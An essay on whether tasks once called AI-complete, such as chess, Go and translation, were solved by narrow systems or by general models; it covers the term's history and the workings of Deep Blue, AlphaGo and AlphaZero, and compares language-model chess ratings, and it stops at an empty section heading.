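# Whether tasks once thought to need general intelligence were beaten by narrow systems or by general models

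## What was claimed, and what "narrow" and "general" mean

Researchers in artificial intelligence call a task "AI-complete" when they believe it is as hard as building general intelligence, so that a machine able to do it could also do more or less everything else a human mind can. They have said this of understanding language, translating it, interpreting images and reasoning with common sense, and some said much the same of chess. Machines now do most of these things, but people still dispute what kind of machine did them. Some of the tasks were done by programs that could do nothing else, and others by programs that could already do a great deal else. The conclusions people draw about the future of the technology depend on which of these they consider the normal case.

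### Where the term comes from

According to *AI-Complete*, an Alignment Forum reference article by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s. She modeled it on "NP-complete", a term from the mathematical theory of how hard problems are for computers. Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 UCLA doctoral thesis on daydreaming, a subject Mueller and Dyer had already addressed in *Towards a Computational Theory of Human Daydreaming* (1985). Mueller wrote that daydreaming was another AI-complete problem, and that anyone who could solve one artificial intelligence problem could solve all the others.

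The term reached a wider public in 1991 through the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang that Eric Raymond edited. It said that solving an AI-complete problem "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", meaning the construction of a human-level intelligence. Its examples were vision and the ability to understand and speak a language, both at a human level. The entry said these might look like separate modules, but every attempt "so far (1991)" had failed because of the amount of context they seemed to require. Later versions of the entry, *AI-complete*, changed that date to 1993, 1996 and, in the online dictionary, 2003. The entry also loosely glossed the term as "just too hard".

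By contrast, to call a problem NP-complete is to state a theorem about it. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". These problems are connected by reductions. *The Karp Dataset* (2025) defines a reduction from problem A to problem B as a mapping f that turns every input x of A into an input f(x) of B with the same answer. Suppose you have a list of which party guests know each other, and you want to find out whether some five of them all know one another. If you have a program that looks for five mutual strangers, you can swap "knows" and "does not know" for every pair of guests and run the program on the new list to get your answer.

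A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a computer can quickly convert every other problem in NP into it. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Richard Karp showed that many familiar problems have this property. The concept matters because a fast algorithm for any one of these problems would yield a fast algorithm for all of them.

Nobody had reductions of this sort for the tasks on the AI-complete list. To turn a perfect translator into a theorem prover, for example, you would need a way to convert any mathematical question into a passage whose translation contains the proof, and there is no reason to think such a passage exists. Researchers relied on informal arguments instead. In a 1992 encyclopedia article, Stuart Shapiro reasoned that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. The premise is plausible,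 but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system might have all that knowledge and still be unable to plan a journey or learn a trade.

Several people tried to define the difficulty of AI problems mathematically. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who were designing the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, counted a problem as hard if no current program solved it and the AI community agreed that it was hard to find one that would. Under this definition, hardness depends on professional opinion at the time. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) proposed a model of computation that includes a human, so that problems can be classified by how much of the work the person and the machine each do.

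The most ambitious attempt was Roman Yampolskiy's 2012 paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. He imagined a "Human Oracle", a function that takes a string of symbols and returns whatever answer any human mind could produce. He calls a problem AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a fast procedure can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it. His first example is the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge takes it for a person. Any problem a human can solve can be converted into a Turing test by having the judge ask it as a question and expect the solution as the reply. Yampolskiy then converted the Turing test into question answering by rephrasing each of the judge's remarks as a question, and converted question answering into speech understanding by running the written questions through text-to-speech software.

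This works, but only because any other problem can be posed in an unrestricted conversation. Assuming that a machine gives a human-level reply to every possible question amounts to assuming that it can do everything. The construction is little help with tasks that take a limited kind of input, which are the ones on which machines and people have actually competed. Yampolskiy lists machine translation only as a strong candidate. He rules chess out because a starting position on a standard board can hold only limited information, which is a reasonable argument, though he made it fifteen years after a computer had beaten the world champion. Alex_Altair and Costanza R seem right that, despite attempts to formalise the term, people mostly use it to convey that a problem is very hard.

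### Two claims under one label

In the 1980s, calling a task AI-complete could mean either that no machine could do it without general intelligence, or that we could learn how intelligence works from a machine that did it. Douglas Hofstadter made the first kind of claim in 1979, when he predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent.

*Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery 1994, first presented in 1988) describes a division in the field between "hard" AI, whose proponents wanted to simulate human intelligence in full and saw their work as a branch of cognitive science, and "soft" AI, whose proponents wanted useful machines and would use any tricks that produced them. For researchers in the hard camp, building an intelligence and explaining one were the same project, which helps explain why people conflated the two. Mallery thought the division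 was a false dichotomy, but he recognised that a program can perform a task without explaining how people do it. The expert systems of the day, which applied hand-written rules to problems in a specialist field, copied the outward behaviour of experts without capturing how experts solve problems.

Refuting the two claims also takes different evidence. If a program that can only play chess beats every human player, then chess does not require general intelligence, however the program works. But we would have to examine how it works to find out whether it teaches us anything about the mind. Conversely, a task might require general intelligence, and engineers might build a machine that has it through a training process whose product they cannot explain.

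If a narrow system succeeds at a task, that refutes the claim that the task needs general intelligence. A general system's success doesn't prove the claim, because a narrow system might also have succeeded if people had kept working on one. The lack of a narrow solution therefore supports the claim only to the extent that people tried to find one.

Much also depends on what counts as doing the task. A narrow system's success on a restricted version does not refute a claim about the full version. Expert systems, for example, handled restricted versions of problems on the AI-complete list but failed on the full versions. Yampolskiy makes a similar distinction within question answering. He thought stand-alone questions were already within reach of machines such as IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but that only questions that depend on earlier parts of a conversation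 would suffice for the Turing test.

Historians of AI, including Pamela McCorduck, have noted that people tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. They call this the AI effect, often hinting that the standard has been changed unfairly. But people are sometimes right to revise their view that a task needs general intelligence. If a program with no other abilities can do the task, then the task didn't need it.

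### Narrow systems, general models and general methods

A narrow system is built or trained for a single task or family of tasks and is of little use for anything else. Expert systems are a clear example. Mallery estimated that they contained between 300 and 15,000 rules, all covering a small part of some field, and that a moderately complex one took about two years to build. When a problem went beyond what the programmers had foreseen, the system failed abruptly and could not recover, a defect known as brittleness.

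A general model is a single trained model that performs many unrelated tasks with the same weights, which are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues against a stronger definition of generality, the ability to solve any problem. If the class of problems has no limits, it includes some that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop running. If the class is limited so that a system can solve everything in it, the definition's meaning comes entirely from those limits. Generality is therefore always relative to some family of tasks, and comes in degrees.

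A general method is a procedure for learning or searching that engineers can apply to many tasks, whether or not each resulting system does only one. If the same learning procedure produces a chess player in one run and a Go player in another, the method is general, but each player is a narrow system that cannot play the other's game. Mallery was already making this distinction in the 1980s. He used "domain independence" to describe the inference process, which operates on the form of the knowledge and not on its particular content. What the system can conclude still depends on the knowledge someone has put in. Much confusion about whether "general AI" won a given contest comes from calling a system general because its method is general.

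A system can be narrow in its training data, its abilities or its use, as three ways of building a junk email filter show. An office could train a small program only on messages that staff have marked as junk or not junk. That filter has narrow training data and a narrow ability. The office could instead take a language model trained on a large part of the web and replace the component that produces words with one that can output only "junk" or "not junk". This filter has broad training data but can do only one thing. Or the office could leave the language model whole and give it a standing instruction to sort the mail. Its data and abilities are then broad and only its use is narrow, since the same model would write poems or debug code if given a different instruction. Someone reading their email may be unable to tell the three filters apart.

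### Pretraining, fine-tuning and few-shot prompting

The second and third filters depend on building AI systems in stages, which is now the usual method for language. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers train a model on broad data before anyone has chosen a particular task for it. A language model's data are text, split into short pieces called tokens, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. For a text x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the model gives a probability p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) to each token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of −log p over the whole text. The penalty −log p is large when the model gave the actual token a low probability, and close to zero when it gave a probability close to 1. Because the text includes arithmetic and French, a model that has learned some of both will predict it better, even though nobody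 told it to learn either.

Fine-tuning further trains a pretrained model, adjusting its weights on a smaller set of data chosen for a task or behaviour. An engineer might fine-tune a model on several thousand labelled emails to get a junk filter, or on examples of helpful replies to many kinds of requests to get a chat assistant. So fine-tuning doesn't always make a model narrower, and it can make a broad range of abilities easier to use.

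Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights. The user puts a few worked examples into the model's input and leaves the last one unfinished. Given "bread: pain; cheese: fromage; milk:", a model that predicts text well should continue with "lait", the most likely next word in such a document. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) states that a good enough language model should be able to perform any task if the user can write a prompt that makes doing the task the way to predict the next token. Alec Radford and colleagues in 2019, and Tom Brown and colleagues in 2020, tested this idea by training the best language models they could and prompting them to do arbitrary tasks. Brown's group made the number of weights, the amount of text and the computing power used for training as large as possible, because earlier work had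 found that these mattered most.

The same paper points out that prompting is not guaranteed to work. A model can be very good at predicting text in general and still do poorly at a particular task. One has to test a pretrained model to find out how much it can do.

### Two readings of the record

One reading, here called the narrow-systems reading, is that researchers have repeatedly mistaken difficult tasks for tasks that need general intelligence. Once engineers found the right representation, search procedure or training signal, a system with no wider competence could do the task, as with chess, Go and *Jeopardy!*. On this reading, the same should happen with more tasks.

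According to the general-models reading, those contests were special cases, and the tasks that motivated the term "AI-complete", such as translation and common sense, were beaten mainly by broadly trained models. *Language and Thought* (2025) offers a version of this view in which only large language models succeed at general reasoning, because natural language encodes information about the world compactly enough to make inference computationally manageable.

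The choice between these readings matters to people who want to build narrow superhuman systems instead of general AI. They hope for a machine that designs medicines or proves theorems far better than any person but lacks the other abilities that make general AI dangerous. Such machines are feasible if the narrow-systems reading is right, and the world could forgo general AI without losing much. If the general-models reading is right, a machine that designs medicines may need the same broad training they hoped to avoid. Its builders could still restrict it to medicines, but only as the office restricts its language model to sorting mail, with an instruction that someone can change.

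## Chess

People who think narrow systems beat the tasks once thought to need general intelligence usually cite chess first. Chess is useful to their argument because several researchers had written, years before a program won, what they thought a winning program would show.

### The predictions

In 1958 the artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing a chess program, said that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". There are too many possible games for a computer to examine them all, so they expected a strong program to need something like a person's judgement about which moves to consider. On that assumption, building a machine that played well would also help us learn how people think.

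Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, forecast that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, provided that the rules let it compete. Simon had read the text to operations researchers in November 1957. They did not specify what sort of machine it would be. They also expected computers to handle, within "a visible future", the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds (passage reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

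Hofstadter made the strongest prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he wrote that programs able to beat anyone at chess would not be exclusively chess programs. They would be "programs of general intelligence" and as temperamental as people. If asked for a game, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

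### How Deep Blue worked

IBM's Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, could not hold a conversation. Like most chess programs before it, it looked ahead by building a tree of possible moves. Each level of the tree is one player's turn, or "ply". An evaluation function scores each position at the bottom of the tree. The score can be measured in pawns, and positive numbers favor White. The program then works back up the tree, assuming that White will choose the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest.

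Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less work, because it skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each:

| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +5, +8 | +3 |
| B | +2, skipped, skipped | at most +2 |
| C | +6, +4, +7 | +4 |

The program examines all of Black's replies to A and finds that White can be sure of +3. It then finds a reply to B that leads to +2, so it can drop B without checking the other replies, which could only lower B's score. It has to check every reply to C, and all of them lead to scores above +3, so C is the best move. The program has scored seven of the nine positions.

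In a deeper tree, the program tracks alpha, the score White can already guarantee, and beta, the score Black can already hold White to. It abandons a position as soon as alpha is at least as large as beta. The saving grows quickly with depth. If every position offers b legal moves, a plain search to an even depth of d plies scores b^d positions, whereas alpha-beta scores only 2b^(d/2) − 1 if it always tries the best move first. With 40 moves per position and six plies, plain search scores about 4.1 billion positions and alpha-beta 128,000. No program can order its moves perfectly, because it would then not need to search, but a sensible guess helps a lot. Deep Blue's chips tried captures first, starting with low-valued pieces taking high-valued ones.

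In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe the machine they built. The 1997 version had 480 chips that did nothing but search and evaluate chess positions, connected to an IBM computer with 30 processors. One processor searched the top of the tree and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a few plies further and left the last four or five to the chips. The machine averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match. It searched about 100 million a second in positions full of threats and close to 200 million, the speed usually given in accounts of the match, in quiet ones.

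Deep Blue used some of its speed to search certain lines more deeply than others. The team wanted this because an earlier machine of theirs, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who plainly saw much further than it did along the lines that mattered. When one side made a forcing move, such as a check, and the other had only one good reply, the program gave that line credit, and gave more when there were fewer reasonable alternatives. Once a line had built up 2.5 credits, the program searched it one ply deeper, and at 3.25 it searched two plies deeper. Waiting for credit to build up helped because a single forced exchange is easy to search anyway, while a series of them often leads to a combination that is easy to miss. In three minutes Deep Blue could search every line to a depth of about 12 plies. The team estimated that a smaller version of the machine searched some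 lines to nearly 40 plies in two test positions from the 1997 match.

Deep Blue's evaluation function added up the values of about 8,000 features of a position. To value the rooks, for example, a chip checked each file (column) of the board for whether an enemy pawn stood on it, which of four kinds of obstacle blocked it, whether a friendly pawn stood on it, whether zero, one or two rooks had a clear view along it, and how central it was. That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, and the chip looked up the value of each in a table. It also gave a rook about half credit for a file on which its own pawn could capture and so might soon move out of the way. Campbell and colleagues say this refinement was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. They set most of the values by hand. They used software to help in two places, and in one of them they found that they had been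 undervaluing the pawns that shelter a king.

Deep Blue also had an opening book of about 4,000 positions, prepared by four grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin. In positions outside the book, the program gave a bonus worth up to half a pawn to moves that had done well in a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. Its endgame databases covered every position with five or fewer pieces and recorded whether the side to move was in a losing position.

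### The matches and what they refuted

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, first played Deep Blue in February 1996. The machine won the opening game and the score was 2–2 after four, but Kasparov won the last two games and the match, 4–2. IBM's team then more than doubled the number of chips, from 216 to 480. But they considered the search good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function, adding features to deal with particular weaknesses that Kasparov and Benjamin had exposed. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997, 3½–2½.

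A one-game margin over six games is too small to show which player was stronger, and Hofstadter had spoken of programs that could beat anyone. Later engines removed any doubt that programs could do this. The reason for the match win is less clear, because Campbell and colleagues credit no single factor and report no ablation that would separate the effect of speed from that of chess knowledge. They do make clear that the prepared openings and endgame databases mattered least, since none of the openings prepared for Kasparov came up and only one game got near the databases.

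Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's prediction, because it could only play chess. The 1957 forecast came true some thirty years late. According to AGIRecord, an online collection of AI predictions, the best programs of 1968 were still well below master level. The 1958 remark about the core of human intellect is harder to judge, because it describes only what a successful machine would "seem" to have done. But the reasoning behind it was wrong. Simon admitted in 1996 that he had not foreseen that brute force, more than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. A machine could succeed at chess without adding much to our knowledge of how people play it.

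### Arguments about whether Deep Blue was thinking

Hofstadter gave up his view before Deep Blue had won. In The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report on the 1996 match, he said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking much as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings.

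This argument depends on the premise that Deep Blue did not think, which Simon denied in the same report. He held that thinking is recognising patterns and searching selectively, and that Deep Blue did some of both. His account is slightly too generous to the machine. According to the report, Deep Blue recognised and discarded useless moves, as Kasparov does, but alpha-beta search drops a move when comparing two numbers shows that it cannot matter, which takes no feel for chess. Deep Blue's deeper search of forcing lines is a better example of selectivity. Whether or not it thought, Deep Blue could only play chess, so the dispute does not affect whether chess requires general intelligence.

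The philosopher John Searle dismissed the whole discussion as nonsense. He said chess is mathematically trivial because the players can see everything and every position has an optimal move, so a machine that wins at it is no more important than a pocket calculator. But the existence of an optimal move doesn't help anyone find it. Deep Blue could not work out the best move in most positions, so it needed 8,000 features to estimate who was ahead. Searle was more convincing when he said that chess is not like football or war. A chess program is given the exact position and the definition of winning.

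Newell's *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983) describes a version of the AI effect in which critics deny machines whichever mental abilities seem problematic at the time. Hofstadter partly fits this description. In 1979 he compared chess with the creative arts, but in 1996 he called it less lofty than music and literature, which he said require a soul. However, he had also made a definite prediction, and he acknowledged when it failed. The evidence supported his new opinion of chess but had no bearing on his opinion of music.

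Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, told his students after the first match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. After Deep Blue won, McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed with the sceptics that the machine was unintelligent, but he thought so because it was narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. Many commentators called it unintelligent because it searched "blindly" through millions of moves. McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. For example, a grandmaster's skill might come mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, even though the right idea just seems to occur to the grandmaster. If a computer made the same comparisons, we would call it blind because we could watch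 it work through them.

That is a good answer to the argument from blindness, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue had any intelligence, since many stupid processes are also made of stupid steps. McDermott argued that the machine was "a little bit" intelligent because it knew a tremendous amount about a very narrow area. He used the same airplane comparison as Hofstadter but drew the opposite lesson, that an airplane really does fly even though it doesn't flap its wings. Both accepted that Deep Blue found its moves differently from a grandmaster, but they disagreed about whether "thinking" means finding good moves the way people do or finding them by any method.

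Davis had a much lower estimate of what Deep Blue knew. In a review written after the 1996 match, when the program could beat almost anyone but had just lost to Kasparov, he said it knew "astonishingly little about chess". It could not explain what checkmate is, or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Yet its chips could detect pins, passed pawns and trapped bishops, and McDermott pointed out that chess masters could follow a log of its calculations, which was why IBM refused to show Kasparov the logs during the match. I think both descriptions are accurate.

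 The machine held a great deal of chess knowledge, in a form that it could use only to score positions.

Davis also argued that the 1996 result proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, seeing where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov fifteen months later, so chess no longer supported that argument. Davis had allowed for this, and said that a reasoner who can abstract would still have far greater capacities than one who cannot. That may be true, but it is then a claim about tasks other than chess. Deep Blue won without general intelligence of its own, but it depended on engineers who had it. They used abstraction to study its defeats, work out what it had misjudged and redesign it, which the program could not have done for itself.

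John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, was more concerned with the contest's effect on research. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) wrote that if geneticists had concentrated on breeding flies to race, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies", and complained that his field had behaved the same way. Human players ignore unpromising moves, reject a move because a similar one has already failed, and divide the board into regions they can analyse separately. McCarthy believed programs would need all these habits for problems harder than chess, but programmers had tried the first two and then dropped them in favour of computing power. On a board 32 squares wide, he said, people would play almost as well as usual, while existing programs would be unable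 to search deeply. He wanted tournaments to severely limit computation, because he was sure a program could play at champion level with far less of it.

Later engines have largely supported McCarthy's last point. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) used the free chess engine Stockfish as one of its test opponents. Limited to 3,000 positions per move, Stockfish still had a higher rating than the median grandmaster. Deep Blue, at its average speed, examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes. Stockfish does more work on each position because it scores them with a neural network, but it still does far less computation in total. Only some of this reduction comes from the habits McCarthy had in mind. Modern engines ignore unpromising moves, but they still treat the board as a whole, and their evaluation comes from training. AlphaZero,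 a program that learned by self-play, beat the best engines that used hand-written evaluation, and Stockfish's developers later abandoned that method.

### How well general models play

General models can now play chess too, though their developers did not build them for it. Researchers measure their strength with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, in which the gap between two players predicts the result. A player with rating R who meets an opponent with rating R′ has an expected score of

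E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players should each score 50%, and a player who is 400 points ahead should score about 91%. Only the gap matters. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating means something only in relation to a particular pool of players.

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) first tested language models against a program that picks its moves at random. A model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move, and it lost the game if it repeatedly failed to give a valid instruction. Most models could not beat the random player consistently. Those with special training in step-by-step reasoning won 45% of their games on average, and the others won less than 1%, mainly because they broke the rules of the exercise. The researchers then matched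 the best few against an adjustable engine whose levels correspond to chess.com ratings. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, was rated at about 758, only slightly better than the site's average player.

Ten months later, Bhaskar and colleagues obtained much higher figures. Each model played 32 games against eight engine opponents, and the ratings followed the scale of another website, Lichess. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2071 and Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 2201, against 2730 for the median grandmaster. (The paper's main subject is a hybrid system that joins a language model to a chess network and reached 2697.)

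It would be a mistake to subtract 758 from 2071 and call the difference progress. The creators of *LLM Chess* themselves warn on their *LLM Chess Leaderboard* that ratings from different pools are not comparable, and o3 was also on a low setting while the newer models were on a high one. A public leaderboard called chessbenchllm, which approximates Lichess ratings for slower games, shows how much the set-up matters:

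| Model | Kolasani and colleagues (chess.com) | Bhaskar and colleagues (Lichess) | chessbenchllm (Lichess, slow games), November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 758 (low setting) | – | 1334 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (high) | – | 2071 | 1587 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (high) | – | 2201 | 2178 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | – | – | 1867 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | – | – | 1996 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | – | – | 2243 |

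The two Lichess-based figures for Gemini-3.1-Pro are nearly the same, but those for GPT-5.6-Sol differ by 484 points, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. By the error formula that Kolasani and colleagues use, 32 games against those eight opponents leave an uncertainty of roughly 180 points either way, and the leaderboard's range for the model goes up only to 1758. Differences in the prompts, the opponents or the treatment of illegal moves may be responsible. On chessbenchllm, a model that makes an illegal move gets one more try and then forfeits the game.

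Ratings are safer to compare within one leaderboard. On chessbenchllm, GPT-6 Astra is rated 662 points above o3, which came out 17 months earlier, and should score about 98% against it. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has played only 13 games, so its rating could plausibly be from 2038 to 2449. The site estimates that its score is equivalent to about 2130 on the International Chess Federation's scale, the level of a strong club player.

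Chess skill in language models has not risen steadily with general ability. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is rated 378 on its high setting, about the same as a player that picks moves at random (400). GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model with no special training in reasoning, is rated 1643.

Specialist chess engines remain far ahead of general models. On Bhaskar and colleagues' scale, Stockfish is rated 2,838 when limited to 3,000 positions per move, so Gemini-3.1-Pro should score about 2.5% against it. Without that limit, engines of this kind evaluate millions of positions per second, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026) gives Stockfish a rating of 3,653, but that rating comes from games between engines and isn't directly comparable with the 2,838.

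Hofstadter expected that a program able to beat anyone at chess would also be able to discuss poetry. Some programs can now play chess and discuss poetry, but they lose at chess to programs that can only play chess.

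## Go

Go programmers did not expect Deep Blue's method to work for Go. In Go, two players take turns placing identical stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it, and the aim is to enclose more territory than the opponent.

### Why people expected Go to resist

George Johnson's *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) appeared in The New York Times two months after Kasparov's defeat. In it, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, said brute-force search was worthless for Go and a program would have to "play smart like a person". Johnson wrote that if a machine ever beat a human champion, it would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming "as good as the real thing".

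Go is hard for computers partly because it has so many legal moves, on average about 200 per turn by Johnson's figure, compared with about 35 in chess. Four moves can lead to about 1.6 billion positions in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Johnson calculated that a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead in Go, even if it skipped most of the possible sequences.

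The other problem was that nobody could write a usable evaluation function, and faster hardware would not have solved that. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and a single stone can give the other player a large territory. A lot depends on whether a group is "alive", meaning the opponent can never capture it, and experts judge this by recognising patterns they find hard to put into words. Fotland gave his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking weak groups. Hut still thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within a few months.

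Programmers later partly overcame this with Monte Carlo programs, which play a position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and score it by how often each side wins. These programs need no Go knowledge beyond the rules. One of them, Fuego, had a professional in serious trouble on a small board in 2009, as its developers recount in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* On the full board, these programs reached only the level of strong amateurs.

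### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo. AlphaGo's neural networks learned to judge which moves deserve attention and who is winning, which programmers had been unable to write down as rules. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained the networks in stages.

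The AlphaGo team began with a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. They trained it on 30 million positions from games on an online server, adjusting its weights to make the human player's move more probable. On positions it had not seen before, its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system. The team also trained a much cruder policy that matched only 24% of the time but ran 1,500 times faster.

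Predicting what a person would play is different from winning, so the team then made a copy of the policy network and improved it by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure changed the weights ρ in proportion to

z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

for each move a that the network had made in a position s, where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every move in a won game became more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. This blames some good moves for defeats they did not cause, but over enough games the good moves turn up more often in wins. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

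The last network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on complete human games, which it memorised because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions generated by the self-play network, each from a different game, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

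During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeatedly walks down a tree of possible moves, at each step choosing the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) ∝ P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average result of earlier walks through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is how many times the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.4 and the search has tried it nine times. Its bonus is proportional to 0.4/(1 + 9), or 0.04. An untried move with a probability of 0.1 has a bonus proportional to 0.1, so the search will try it next unless the first move has a clearly higher Q. When the search reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout and uses this score to update every move on the path. When time runs out,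 it plays the move it has visited most.

Silver and colleagues also ran an ablation of the kind missing for Deep Blue. They tried versions that scored positions with the value network alone or with playouts alone, and the version that mixed the two equally won at least 95% of its games against the others. The search also worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger one from self-play. The team guessed that this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

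AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Almost all commentators said no human would have played AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, and DeepMind's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would have chosen it. Lee said the move changed his mind about whether a program based on probability could be creative. One of the engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean (2026) largely agrees in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. She teaches AlphaGo to students at Cornell and says most of its parts are familiar to them.

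Fotland was right that brute force would not be enough, and AlphaGo did rely on something like a human player's ability to recognize patterns, much of which it learned from human games. But Johnson's conclusion didn't follow, because AlphaGo, like Deep Blue, could do nothing except play its game.

### What the later versions removed

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games. It started with the rules and random play, and after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

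It may seem odd that a program can improve with nobody better to learn from. It can because its search plays better than its network does alone, so the network can learn from the search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that training minimizes:

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

A single network now produces both the move probabilities p and the predicted result v. The first term penalises it for mispredicting the actual result z. The second term is the −log p penalty used in training language models, where the target π is the share of visits the search gave to each move. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The next search uses the improved network and finds even better moves.

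The same paper introduced AlphaZero, which dropped the parts of the method that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, which is not true in chess or in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero used one algorithm, one network design and one group of settings for all three games, apart from a noise level that depended on the number of legal moves. It then played 100 games against a leading program in each:

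| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three days' training) | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero at Go with a score of 60%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 70 Elo points, and DeepMind had trained other copies of AlphaGo Zero for far longer than the one it beat. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though that training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games. It searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

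*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. That is true of the algorithm, but it produced three narrow systems, one for each game. Silver and colleagues trained each network separately from random weights, so nothing learned in chess helped with Go. The chess network could not take a Go board as input.

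AlphaZero's search still needed the rules to work out which position follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learned a substitute for them. One part of its network turns the board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another part predicts how that state will change after a move, and the search uses these predictions to look ahead. MuZero was still superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and it set a new record on a collection of Atari video games, where it saw only the screen. It planned without the rules, but it still had to practise in an environment that enforced them and reported who had won.

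### How an amateur beat the strongest programs

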